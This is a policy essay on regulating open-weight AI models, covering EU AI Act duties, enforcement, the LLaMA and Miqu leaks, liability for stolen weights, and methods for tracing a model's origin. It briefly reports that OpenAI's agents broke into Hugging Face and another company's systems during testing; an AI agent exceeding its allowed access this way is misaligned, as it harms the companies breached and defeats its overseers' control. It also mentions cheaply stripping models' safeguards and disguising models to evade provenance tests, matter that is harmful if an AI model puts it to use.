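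The firm could do much of the testing. With the weights, it could run benchmarks for hacking or biology, hire specialists to attack the model, and remove the refusals to see how the model behaves without them. This would be expensive for a maker of travel apps. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits per weight, which exceeds the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips. The firm would also have to pay outside experts, since it is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge an answer about pathogens.

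Other duties would be close to impossible for the firm to meet. It does not know what text the laboratory used, so it cannot write an honest summary of the training data or explain how the laboratory handled copyright. For its notification, it would have to estimate the training compute from the model's architecture, and for K3 such estimates differ more than thirtyfold. The duty to protect the weights from theft makes little sense when anyone can download them from a public website. The firm can filter what its own travel app does, but the main danger comes from other people's copies, which it cannot control.

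The firm also has no right to use the model in Spain. The laboratory could sue, and a careful firm would choose another model or ask for separate permission. If the laboratory agreed, its exclusion would no longer be unequivocal, and it would probably become the provider again. The rule therefore mostly affects firms that have ignored or misread a licence, including firms outside Europe that built a product for their home market and later started selling it in the EU. It discourages companies from shipping such models to Europeans, which gives European customers some protection. But the duty begins only when the product goes on sale in Europe, which is too late to affect the publication of the weights.

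If a model's original developer has not excluded the EU market, the European Commission treats a company that alters the model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the alteration took more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, that is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about as much as Moonshot needed to train Kimi K2. Almost all derivatives fall far below this. Removing a model's safeguards does too. The House Homeland Security Committee estimated that this costs a few thousand dollars, yet it could add more risk than a far more expensive round of training. The Commission could still pursue someone who did this, because a significant change in systemic risk also counts.

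### The Commission's powers

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm, it can now request information and documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, including DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K2, have until August 2027 to comply. K3 does not get this extension. Moonshot published K3's weights six days before the enforcement powers began, but the duty to assess a model's risks continues for as long as the model is on the market.

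The Commission usually has to begin by asking the company for information. If the company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office can evaluate open-weight models more easily than closed ones because it can download them. An evaluation would show what a model can do, but not how the developer trained it or whether they tested it before release. European companies that build on a model can also report its provider through a channel the Commission opened in August.

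The AI Office has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff in late July. Fortune (2026) wrote that the office was adding 38 people and named DeepSeek among the companies they would monitor. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff work on general-purpose models by 2030.

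The effect of a fine depends on the developer. For a company with turnover below €500 million, 3% is less than €15 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million. The minimum penalty under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would exceed that in about three weeks. Alibaba's annual revenue is around a trillion yuan, so its maximum fine would be more than €3 billion if the Commission counted the whole group. It also sells goods and cloud services in Europe, so the Commission would have something to collect from. A laboratory with no European assets could leave the fine unpaid.

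### Withdrawing a file that people have copied

The Commission's strongest power is to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On September 11, 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could do this "in extreme cases and where necessary". Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into another company's systems during testing. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

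A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can obey such an order by switching the model off for European customers. Whether a company that has released its weights can obey depends on which measure the Commission orders. In EU product law, withdrawal means stopping further supply, while recall means getting a product back from its users or disabling it. Moonshot could withdraw K3 by deleting the files from its hub page and ending European subscriptions, but it could not recall the copies that people already have.

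A withdrawal order would bind only the provider. It would not by itself oblige a European company to delete its copy, or anyone who has reposted the weights to take them down. Hubs have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. The order would probably still persuade banks, hospitals and larger software companies to stop using the model, since few of them would want to justify keeping it to customers, but people who want the model for an attack would have no reason to stop.

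### Chinese developers so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Euractiv describes two sets of questions. In the first, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, including companies that had published no summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries. In the second, some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent theft of their weights, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

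Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would not say which companies received requests. Some of the Asian companies may well be Chinese, but there is no public record of any action under the AI Act against DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu, and none of the four has published an answer. The Commission's known inquiries into particular incidents concern American companies. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.

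Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that don't sign it must show compliance in some other way. The first list of signatories, published that August, included no Chinese laboratory. By August 2026, roughly 190 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. No Chinese model developer was among them, and 虎嗅网 reports that the only Chinese company listed was Lenovo, the computer maker.

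DeepSeek has dealt with European regulators under laws other than the AI Act. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked how DeepSeek's chatbot handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores on January 29, and the next day the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face. DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which opened a case in June 2025 over missing warnings that the chatbot could make things up. The authority closed the case around the turn of 2026, after DeepSeek offered binding commitments.

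## The 2023 LLaMA leak and whether a leak counts as a release

Moonshot and DeepSeek chose to publish their weights, but Meta's LLaMA weights became public in March 2023 because someone leaked them, violating the terms on which Meta had shared them. Most testing rules take effect when a developer releases a model, so it is unclear whether they apply to a leak and, if so, to whom.

### From research release to torrent

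Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, as a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. It wanted researchers with little computing power to be able to study a strong model. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) uses the words "publicly releasing", but the licence barred commercial use, and Meta decided case by case which academics, officials, civil-society groups and industry laboratories could have the model. Approved applicants got the weights and ran them on their own machines, where Meta could not see what they did.

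A week later, on Friday, March 3, someone posted a torrent link for LLaMA on the anonymous message board 4chan. Torrents let people copy a file from one another without a central host. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the link spread quickly, and one person proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, the code-hosting site. LLaMA matched or beat the much larger GPT-3 on benchmarks, which made it the most powerful language model that anyone could download.

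Meta has never publicly named the person responsible. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that a company spokesperson did not deny the leak, acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", and defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness.

### What the takedowns achieved

Meta relied mainly on copyright. Under American law, a website that ignores a valid copyright notice can become liable for what its users upload, so hosts usually comply quickly. Meta started sending notices within days. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, shared one about a user's LLaMA repository and warned people not to upload the weights. The repository went offline.

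The best-documented notice went to GitHub on March 20. Through a brand-protection firm, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a project called llama-dl and stated that most other users' copies of it also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. However, llama-dl was a script for downloading LLaMA from elsewhere, and GitHub did not hold the weights, which total about 235 gigabytes for the four models at 16 bits per weight. The torrent had no host that could receive a notice, and people who already had the file kept it.

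The removals on Hugging Face were also incomplete. A converted copy of LLaMA under the account name decapoda-research stayed on the site for months, and many hobbyists used it as the base for their own models. Copyright may not protect weights at all, since it covers the original work of human authors and an automated process produces the weights. No court ruled on the question in LLaMA's case.

The notices had more effect on people who wanted to stay within the law. Stanford researchers trained a LLaMA model to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, and calls it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected the copyright. Another academic team published its derivative, Vicuna, only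 as a list of differences from Meta's weights. Using the list required the original LLaMA weights, which by then anyone could get by torrent.

Technical workarounds came faster than legal ones. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop once quantisation had reduced it to about four gigabytes. People who had the file could then run the model without a cloud company or an inference provider, and a takedown notice could not stop them.

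The takedowns probably kept established companies from building products on LLaMA, because their lawyers would have objected to selling something based on a leaked file. Meta itself removed that restraint on July 18, 2023, when it released Llama 2 for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) cited more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model. This time, its staff and outside contractors had attacked the versions fine-tuned for conversation before release to find their faults. But Meta also published the pretrained version, which lacked their safety training.

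### The senators' letter

In June, between the leak and the release of Llama 2, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (U.S. Senate, 2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and blamed Meta for the model's spread. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread because the weights had so little protection, and that the company appeared to have made no meaningful risk assessment even though wide distribution was realistic, "even if unauthorized". They also wrote that LLaMA, when asked, wrote a message from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

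The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what takedown notices it had sent, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers. Remote access would have been the most useful precaution, because Meta could have cut off anyone who misused the model. But it would also have prevented some of the research Meta wanted, since researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings.

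VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment and restated Meta's commitment to open science, and that experts saw the senators' letter as a threat to open-source AI. The letter had no legal force, and Meta had no duty to test LLaMA in 2023. The misuse the senators could cite was fairly minor, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. The leak is good evidence of how quickly weights spread, but we can't infer much from it about how much damage a far more capable model would do.

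### Would LLaMA have needed a test today?

LLaMA would be too small to be covered by the main testing rules of 2026. Training the 65-billion-parameter version on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, assuming six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly 1/180 of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and the FRONTIER Act, and 1/18 of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Warner's bill, which is based on dangerous capabilities rather than compute, would probably not cover it either.

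If a larger model were released and leaked in the same way, whether the leak counted as a release would depend on the wording of each text. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines deployment as a developer's action to release, sell or otherwise provide access to a system outside its own custody. Sending weights to approved researchers fits that definition, so the duty to take part in testing would begin before any leak. The person who posted the link would not be deploying the model, because they are not its developer. This definition is narrower than the position the two senators took in 2023, when they treated the foreseeable spread of the model as Meta's responsibility.

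Warner's bill applies when a provider introduces a model into interstate or foreign commerce. A provider that ships weights to a customer in another state has probably done that, but one whose weights are stolen has not. The FRONTIER Act refers to deploying a model and releasing its weights, and both phrases ordinarily describe something a developer does deliberately.

California's SB 53 does not count giving outsiders access to a model as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer in Meta's position could use that exclusion, since a Meta spokesperson told Vice that the company shared models with researchers "to help us evaluate and improve" them. The argument would be reasonable for a handful of testers, but a court might not accept it for thousands of downloads.

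In the EU, the question is whether a theft places a model on the market. The Court of Justice considered a similar question under the old product-liability rules in *Veedfald* (2001). It explained that the defence for products never put into circulation mainly covers cases where someone other than the producer took the product out of the manufacturing process. By that reasoning, a theft before launch would not place a model on the market. If the developer was already selling access, as most companies with closed models do, its duties applied before the theft and continue after it. The gap therefore mainly concerns models leaked before launch.

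### Four ways to treat a leak

Lawmakers could close this gap with several rules. The table shows the likely result of each rule in three situations where the weights leak before the public launch. In the first, a foreign intelligence service breaks into a laboratory, copies the weights and later puts them online. In the second, a customer with early access leaves the weights on an unprotected server. In the third, a research partner accepts a licence that forbids sharing and uploads the file anyway, which is probably close to what happened with LLaMA.

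| Treatment | Theft by a foreign state | Careless customer | Partner who breaks a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has released the model | Developer pays; a test only if it had already run one | Developer pays; probably a test before the handover | Developer pays; probably a test before the handover |
| The leaker has released the model | In practice nobody pays; no test | Customer pays, if the rule covers carelessness; no test | Partner pays, if anyone can identify it; no test |
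| The leak is a security failure | Developer pays if its security was poor; no test | Customer, developer or both pay; no test | Partner pays, and the developer too if its vetting was lax; no test |
| The duty to test starts before any release | Developer pays for the test; a test unless the theft came during training | Developer pays for the test; a test before the leak | Developer pays for the test; a test before the leak |

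#### The developer's release

The American Superfund statute of 1980, which makes polluters pay to clean up hazardous substances, defines a "release" to include leaking and escaping. A company can avoid liability if a third party alone caused the release and the company took due care, but usually not if the third party was its employee or contractual partner. Applied to AI, such a rule would excuse a careful laboratory whose model a foreign state had stolen, but would usually hold it responsible for leaks by its customers and research partners.

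A developer under that rule would test a model before giving anyone a copy, and would give out fewer copies, so outside researchers would lose access to weights they need. The developer would also have a reason to hide a leak, or to deny that a file circulating online is genuine. A daily fine would never stop, as with Warner's bill and K3, so a fixed penalty would work better.

#### The leaker's release

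This is the fairest result when a partner uploads a file in bad faith. Developers can give each recipient a slightly different copy of the weights so that they can trace a leaked file to its recipient. Criminal law already covers the worst cases. In the United States, stealing trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the theft benefits a foreign government.

Requiring leakers to test models would achieve almost nothing. An anonymous 4chan user will not commission a biosecurity evaluation before posting a link, and an intelligence service will not answer an American summons. If the leaker alone were responsible, the developer would also have less reason to protect its weights, although it would still want to protect its investment.

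#### A security failure

Under this approach the law requires reasonable security and penalises a developer that falls short, whoever took the weights. It does not penalise a developer that took proper care, so that developer has little reason to hide a theft.

It is hard to decide what security is reasonable, because that depends on what the model can do. Meta protected LLaMA mainly with a licence and an application form. That would be reckless for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but sensible for one that can only do things like write simple emails. A developer cannot tell which kind it has without testing the model, so a good security rule also has to require an early test.

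#### A duty that starts earlier

Only testing at the end of training, or before a company's own staff start using a model, reliably produces results before the public has the weights. The SAFE AI Act takes this approach, so it also covers models that a company never plans to release.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why unreleased models matter. DW reports that the models involved included an unreleased one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later said that this model "was never intended for public release", according to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*. A testing duty triggered by release would never have applied to it.

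The burden falls on every developer, including those whose models never leak, and would probably be more delay than expense. A rule that requires testing when training ends is also hard to apply, because companies keep training a model after its main run, save intermediate versions along the way, and could argue that training is not over. Testing before internal use is easier to enforce, because company records show when staff started using a model. Neither rule helps if thieves take the weights midway through training, but unfinished models are usually less capable.

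The strongest arrangement combines early testing with a duty of reasonable security, so that the test result determines how well the developer must guard the weights. Developer liability could then be limited to copies the developer itself distributed.

### Who has to report a stolen model

Existing rules mostly treat a leak as a security failure, and the American ones are weak on reporting. Under SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A laboratory whose weights were stolen would therefore not have to report the theft under this provision until someone was hurt. It would then have 15 days, or less if there were an imminent risk of death or injury. SB 53 does require large developers to describe in their safety frameworks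 how they secure unreleased weights.

New York nearly had a stricter rule. According to National Law Review, the original RAISE Act counted theft, "inadvertent release" or escape of model weights as a safety incident if there was evidence that the event had increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Lawmakers then amended the Act to include the same death-or-injury condition as California's law, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Incident reports must state whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

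Requiring a report only after an injury defeats much of its purpose, because officials could do the most in the first days after a theft. The condition is probably meant to avoid too many reports about minor intrusions, but a rule that covered only the copying of complete frontier weights would produce very few.

American companies listed on a stock exchange must also publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but they need not reveal what the stolen model can do.

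The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to what a regulator would need. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to protect the weights of systemic-risk models against outsiders and insiders until they publish or securely delete them. The promise does not cover a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since stealing it would add little risk. If someone steals the weights, the company must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning about it, even if no one has been harmed. But Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025.

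### Thefts in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no public case from these two years of someone stealing and publishing a leading closed model's finished weights. The closest confirmed event is a breach at Fireworks AI, an American inference provider with more than 10,000 customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that, according to the company's investigation, intruders used internal credentials in early October 2026 to reach "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts. Intruders breached the company again on October 24 through an outside cloud provider.

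林 (2026) recounts in *警惕AI資安風險* that Fireworks found the intrusion on October 6 and began notifying customers the next day. At that point it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets, a finding it corrected on November 9. A five-day reporting deadline that runs from awareness would have started only when investigators learned that models had been accessed.

The affected models were customers' unfinished work, and were probably much less dangerous than a frontier laboratory's. The thieves may not have wanted them. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a financially motivated group, and Fireworks linked the attacks to a wave of crimes in which hackers hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it. Still, the breach exposed weights at a company that had neither developed nor owned them, and a security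 rule that binds only frontier developers would not cover such a company.

Another incident in 2026 involved access to a model without theft of its weights. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that a small group got into Anthropic's Claude Mythos by guessing its online location from information exposed in a breach at a contractor, Mercor, and using access that one member had through contract work. Because the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, the company could shut such users out, which Meta could not do with the leaked LLaMA weights.

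### Testing after a leak

Testing a model after its weights are public can still help people prepare for its risks, though it cannot keep the weights from anyone. If the model is good at finding software flaws, defenders can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. If it gives useful help with pathogens, companies that make DNA to order can screen purchases more strictly. Model hubs and cloud companies could also use the results to decide whether to remove the weights, and the Commerce Secretary would need such evidence to justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act.

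How quickly evaluators can test a leaked model depends heavily on the developer. The developer can confirm whether the file is genuine, supply the software needed to run it and hand over its own test results, which would save evaluators days or weeks. A law could require all of this within a day or two of a leak. Confirmation would also help the people sharing the file, but only a little, since they can run the model and judge for themselves.

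The developer's earlier test results would understate the danger if it tested its product with filters around the model, because the leaked weights do not include those filters. As with any published model, the emergency test should use the weights with the refusals removed, ideally after some cheap further training.

After a leak, officials probably have little time to act if the model is small and more if it is large. LLaMA was running on laptops about a week after it leaked, but a model the size of Kimi K3 needs hardware that few people own. Officials could use the extra time to warn the companies that rent out suitable machines.

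A foreign state that steals a model may keep it secret, leaving no public file to test. But the developer still has its own copy. If it reports the theft, evaluators can test that copy to learn what the stolen model can do, and the agencies that protect power grids and banks can prepare for an attacker with those abilities.

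## Miqu and the problem of unnamed uploaders

LLaMA's developer was known when the model leaked, but Miqu's was not. In January 2024, a pseudonymous account uploaded Miqu, a strong model, to Hugging Face without saying who had trained it. A regulator enforcing a testing mandate would not have known which developer to contact.

### A strong model of unknown origin

The account miqudev created the *miqu-1-70b* repository on January 26, according to its commit history. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* dates the upload of the files to about January 28 and says that an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan the same day. The model had about 70 billion parameters, and miqudev released it only in quantised form, as three files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. At 16 bits per weight, it would have taken up about 140 gigabytes.

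Users soon suspected that Miqu came from the French company Mistral. The instructions on its page used the prompt format that Mistral's models require, and Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan, wondered whether the name was short for "Mistral quantized". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, the company's best open model, on most tests and outscored the stronger Mistral Medium on some. On one benchmark only GPT-4 did better.

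On January 31 Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that Miqu came from Mistral. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

Mensch proposed an edit to the model's page, titled "Might consider attribution", and miqudev accepted it. Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. One user requested removal in a discussion called *Ethical issue(s)*, but others replied that they would share the model by torrent or upload it again. All three files were still on miqudev's page in April 2025.

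By then other people had built on them. An account called 152334H converted the largest file back to 16 bits, which made it easier to alter. Wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* is a 120-layer model made from overlapping blocks of Miqu's 80 layers, and *miquliz 120b GGUF* interleaves Miqu's layers with those of another model. On a page still online in August 2026, wolfram warns that the model "contains leaked weights" and argues that nobody holds copyright in them.

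Companies hosted Miqu too. Users of the hosting service Replicate had run spuuntries' *miqumaid-v1-70b-gguf*, a fine-tuned version, about 14,100 times by September 2024. In June 2026 the inference provider Featherless still listed the converted model, *miqu-1-70b-sf*, on a page that described it as "developed by 152334H", though that account had only changed the file format.

### Whom a testing duty binds

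In the few days before Mensch's post, the uploader, Miqudev, was the only visible party, and the testing rules would hardly have applied to that account. Miqudev had not trained the model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also covers people who substantially modify a model, but quantising one probably doesn't count as substantial modification. Miqudev would probably not be a provider under the EU's AI Act either, since it had not developed the model and does not seem to have supplied it commercially.

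Mistral developed Miqu, but a regulator can't enforce a duty on Mistral if it doesn't know Mistral is involved. The company could have stayed silent, but speaking up was easy because the model was old and the comparisons were flattering. A company whose anonymous model had just helped someone break into a bank would have much less reason to come forward.

A regulator could ask the likely developers whether an anonymous model is theirs, and a law could require them to answer. A training run of 10^26 operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so only a small number of companies could have made a model of that size. The requirement would work for Mistral in Europe or OpenAI in the United States, but a Chinese company could ignore the question.

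Guesses about who made an anonymous model can be wrong. In March 2026 a model called Hunter Alpha appeared anonymously on a platform for developers. Its specifications resembled those expected of DeepSeek's next model, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*, and many assumed that DeepSeek was testing it. RTHK's *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'* (2026) reported that it came from Xiaomi, the phone and car maker. The platform presumably knew who supplied the model, since somebody had to run it and connect it. But someone who uploads downloadable weights doesn't need to stay in contact afterward.

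Compute thresholds are another difficulty, because nobody can tell from a model file how many operations went into training it. By the usual rule of thumb, training the largest Llama 2 took about 8 × 10^23 operations, well below every threshold for testing. Nobody outside Mistral knows how much its retraining added. Rules based on dangerous capabilities, like Warner's bill, suit anonymous models better, because anyone with the weights can run the model and measure what it can do.

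### Hashes and watermarks

The simplest way to identify a file is to compute its hash, a short string derived from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. A hub could keep a list of hashes for leaked or banned models and automatically block exact copies, which would have stopped people from re-uploading Miqu's original files.

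Matching file hashes would not have caught 152334H's conversion. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values, so a weight of 0.137 might become 0.15. Converting the model back to 16 bits stores 0.15 in a new format and does not recover 0.137. The model still gives much the same answers, but almost all of the stored data has changed. Further training also shifts most of the weights slightly, and merging usually averages the weights of two or more models. Some merges, including wolfram's, copy whole layers unchanged. Separate hashes for each layer could catch those, but another round of quantisation would change the layer hashes too.

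A watermark is harder to lose. The developer hides an identifier in the weights before handing them over, and can later check whether a suspicious file contains it. According to *SEAL* (2025), a good watermark must not make the model worse, must distinguish the model's descendants from unrelated models, and should survive an attacker who knows how the method works. Ordinary alterations can also weaken a watermark, so *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests its own against fine-tuning, merging, pruning (deleting parts of a model) and quantisation.

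Mensch said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, but he did not say whether Mistral used it to identify the customer. For a regulator, the main weakness of watermarks is that usually only the developer can read them, so a developer that wants to disown a model can choose not to check. A law could require developers to deposit their detection keys with a body like CAISI, which could check a file without asking the developer.

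### Testing a model by its answers

If there is no usable watermark, evaluators can test statistically whether one model derives from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only the models' answers, so it also works on a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

The test compares a suspect model with a possible parent on a few thousand random prompts. Each prompt is an unfinished sentence of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". The set excludes sentences like "To be or not to", which nearly every model would finish the same way. Both models predict the next token for every prompt, and the similarity score μ is the share of prompts on which their predictions match.

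The score means little by itself, because unrelated models also agree quite often. So the researchers repeat the comparison between the suspect and a set of control models that are clearly not its ancestors. Control model *i* gets a score μᵢ. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect is no closer to the possible parent than to the control:

H₀: μ ≤ μᵢ, against H₁: μ > μᵢ

A z-test then measures whether the gap is too large to be luck. In its standard form, with T prompts and p as the average of the two scores:

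z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 550 of 1,000 prompts and with a control on 450. Then z is about 4.5, and a gap that large would occur by chance about four times in a million. If the suspect agreed with the possible parent on only 480, z would be about 1.3, and the probability of such a gap by chance would be about 9%. With three times as many prompts and the same rates of agreement, that probability would fall to about 1%.

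Because each extra control adds another chance of a false alarm, the researchers apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the overall risk at 5%. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten p-values must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. They call the suspect a derivative only if it passes all ten comparisons. When they don't have a particular parent in mind, they take the most similar model from a list of candidates and controls and test it against all the others.

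The researchers tested the method on two collections from Hugging Face, 100 derivatives of ten popular models and 531 smaller models. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parent-derivative matches it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true ones. When the researchers specified a parent model to check, false matches almost disappeared.

On the second collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of derivatives found from 56% to 77% but lowered accuracy from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up faint similarities that had other causes. The choice of controls matters much more than the number of prompts. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than 10% of the matches in the second collection were correct. If all the controls are general-purpose models, for instance, any two coding models look related.

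The method can also miss a derivative after heavy retraining, and Nikolić and colleagues do not address people who deliberately disguise a model. That is a serious gap for enforcement, because thieves have the strongest reason to disguise one. The researchers tested models of up to about four billion parameters, and it is unclear how well the results apply to much larger ones.

Shared training data can also mislead tests of this kind. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) applied a related method to 32 open-weight models. Models trained independently on identical data scored 0.48 for similarity, higher than the 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base. The method was stable under 8-bit quantisation, but 4-bit copies scored 0.82 to 0.85 against their originals, barely above the 0.81 for the most similar pair of different models. Miqu's smallest file used roughly three bits per weight.

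Still, an output test could have been useful in January 2024. Anyone with an account could query Mistral's paid models and compare their outputs with Miqu's, with Llama 2 and its derivatives among the controls. Agreement between two models is symmetrical, so the test could not have shown whether Miqu was the parent, child or sibling of a Mistral model, but in any of those cases a regulator would have known to contact Mistral.

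### Testing a model by its weights

Open weights allow closer inspection even when the uploader is anonymous. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares two sets of weights to determine whether training began from separate random starting points, and it correctly identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) could distinguish fine-tuned, merged, pruned and quantised descendants from models that had only learned to imitate the original's answers. Simpler comparisons are more fragile. For example, the similarity measured by one method in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) almost disappeared after pruning.

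*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) turned several such methods into a public tool. The paper cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent, and the hub does not verify the parents that uploaders do name. The tool downloads only a 100 to 300 megabyte sample of a model, which takes about two minutes for a model with seven billion parameters. It identified the parent in all 13 test cases and raised no false alarm on 107 mismatched pairs. For one merge of three models, it recovered their proportions to within about one percentage point.

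The tool does not attempt a match if the number of layers has changed, so it could not trace wolfram's 120-layer version of Miqu. It cannot detect distillation, because a distilled model shares no weights with its teacher. Uploaders can also defeat it by deliberately disguising a model. It can only identify parents that are among the 37 base models in its reference collection.

This last limit matters especially for leaks, because the true parent is usually unpublished. A scan of Miqu would probably have pointed to Llama 2, and so to Meta. Miqu was derived from Llama 2, but Meta had no test results for the model Mistral had built from it.

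A match can also leave a model's origin in dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It found a correlation of 0.927 between them, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, the online repository for the analysis went offline, and, as Bin Adil and Aamir note, no neutral party could repeat the test. They consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so their tool reports only that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model. That is enough for a regulator to start asking questions, but probably not to justify a fine.

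### Should uploaders have to identify themselves?

Hubs could instead ask for proof of identity before accepting an upload. This would mostly affect individuals and small groups. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, uploaded between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, and 61% of those accounts made only one. The firm counted repositories and sorted them with an AI classifier whose accuracy it did not measure. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags that advertised missing safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

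The copies are much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of them. One belongs to a self-described team that takes requests from the public, and another to a student who converts models of all kinds. Identity checks would add little, since at least some of these people are already easy to find and no testing rule forbids what they do. The third account has since disappeared from the hub, but copies of its models remain elsewhere, and knowing its owner's name would not have removed them.

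Identity checks would work best on people like the employee who leaked Miqu, because someone with a job to lose would probably not upload a customer's model under their own name. The checks would also make it harder for a banned user to return. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an account that uploaded a fake model containing password-stealing software on November 24 and came back under a new name five hours later.

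But many people have good reasons for using a pseudonym. Some have employers who forbid side projects. Some live in countries where publishing a model that discusses banned subjects could get them arrested. Researchers often post models from anonymous accounts while a conference reviews their paper, because reviewers must not know who wrote it. The group that accused Huawei might never have published its analysis under real names. A hub that checked identities would also have to store or process identity documents that could be stolen. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

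In the United States, a law requiring uploaders to identify themselves would probably face a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), though courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech.

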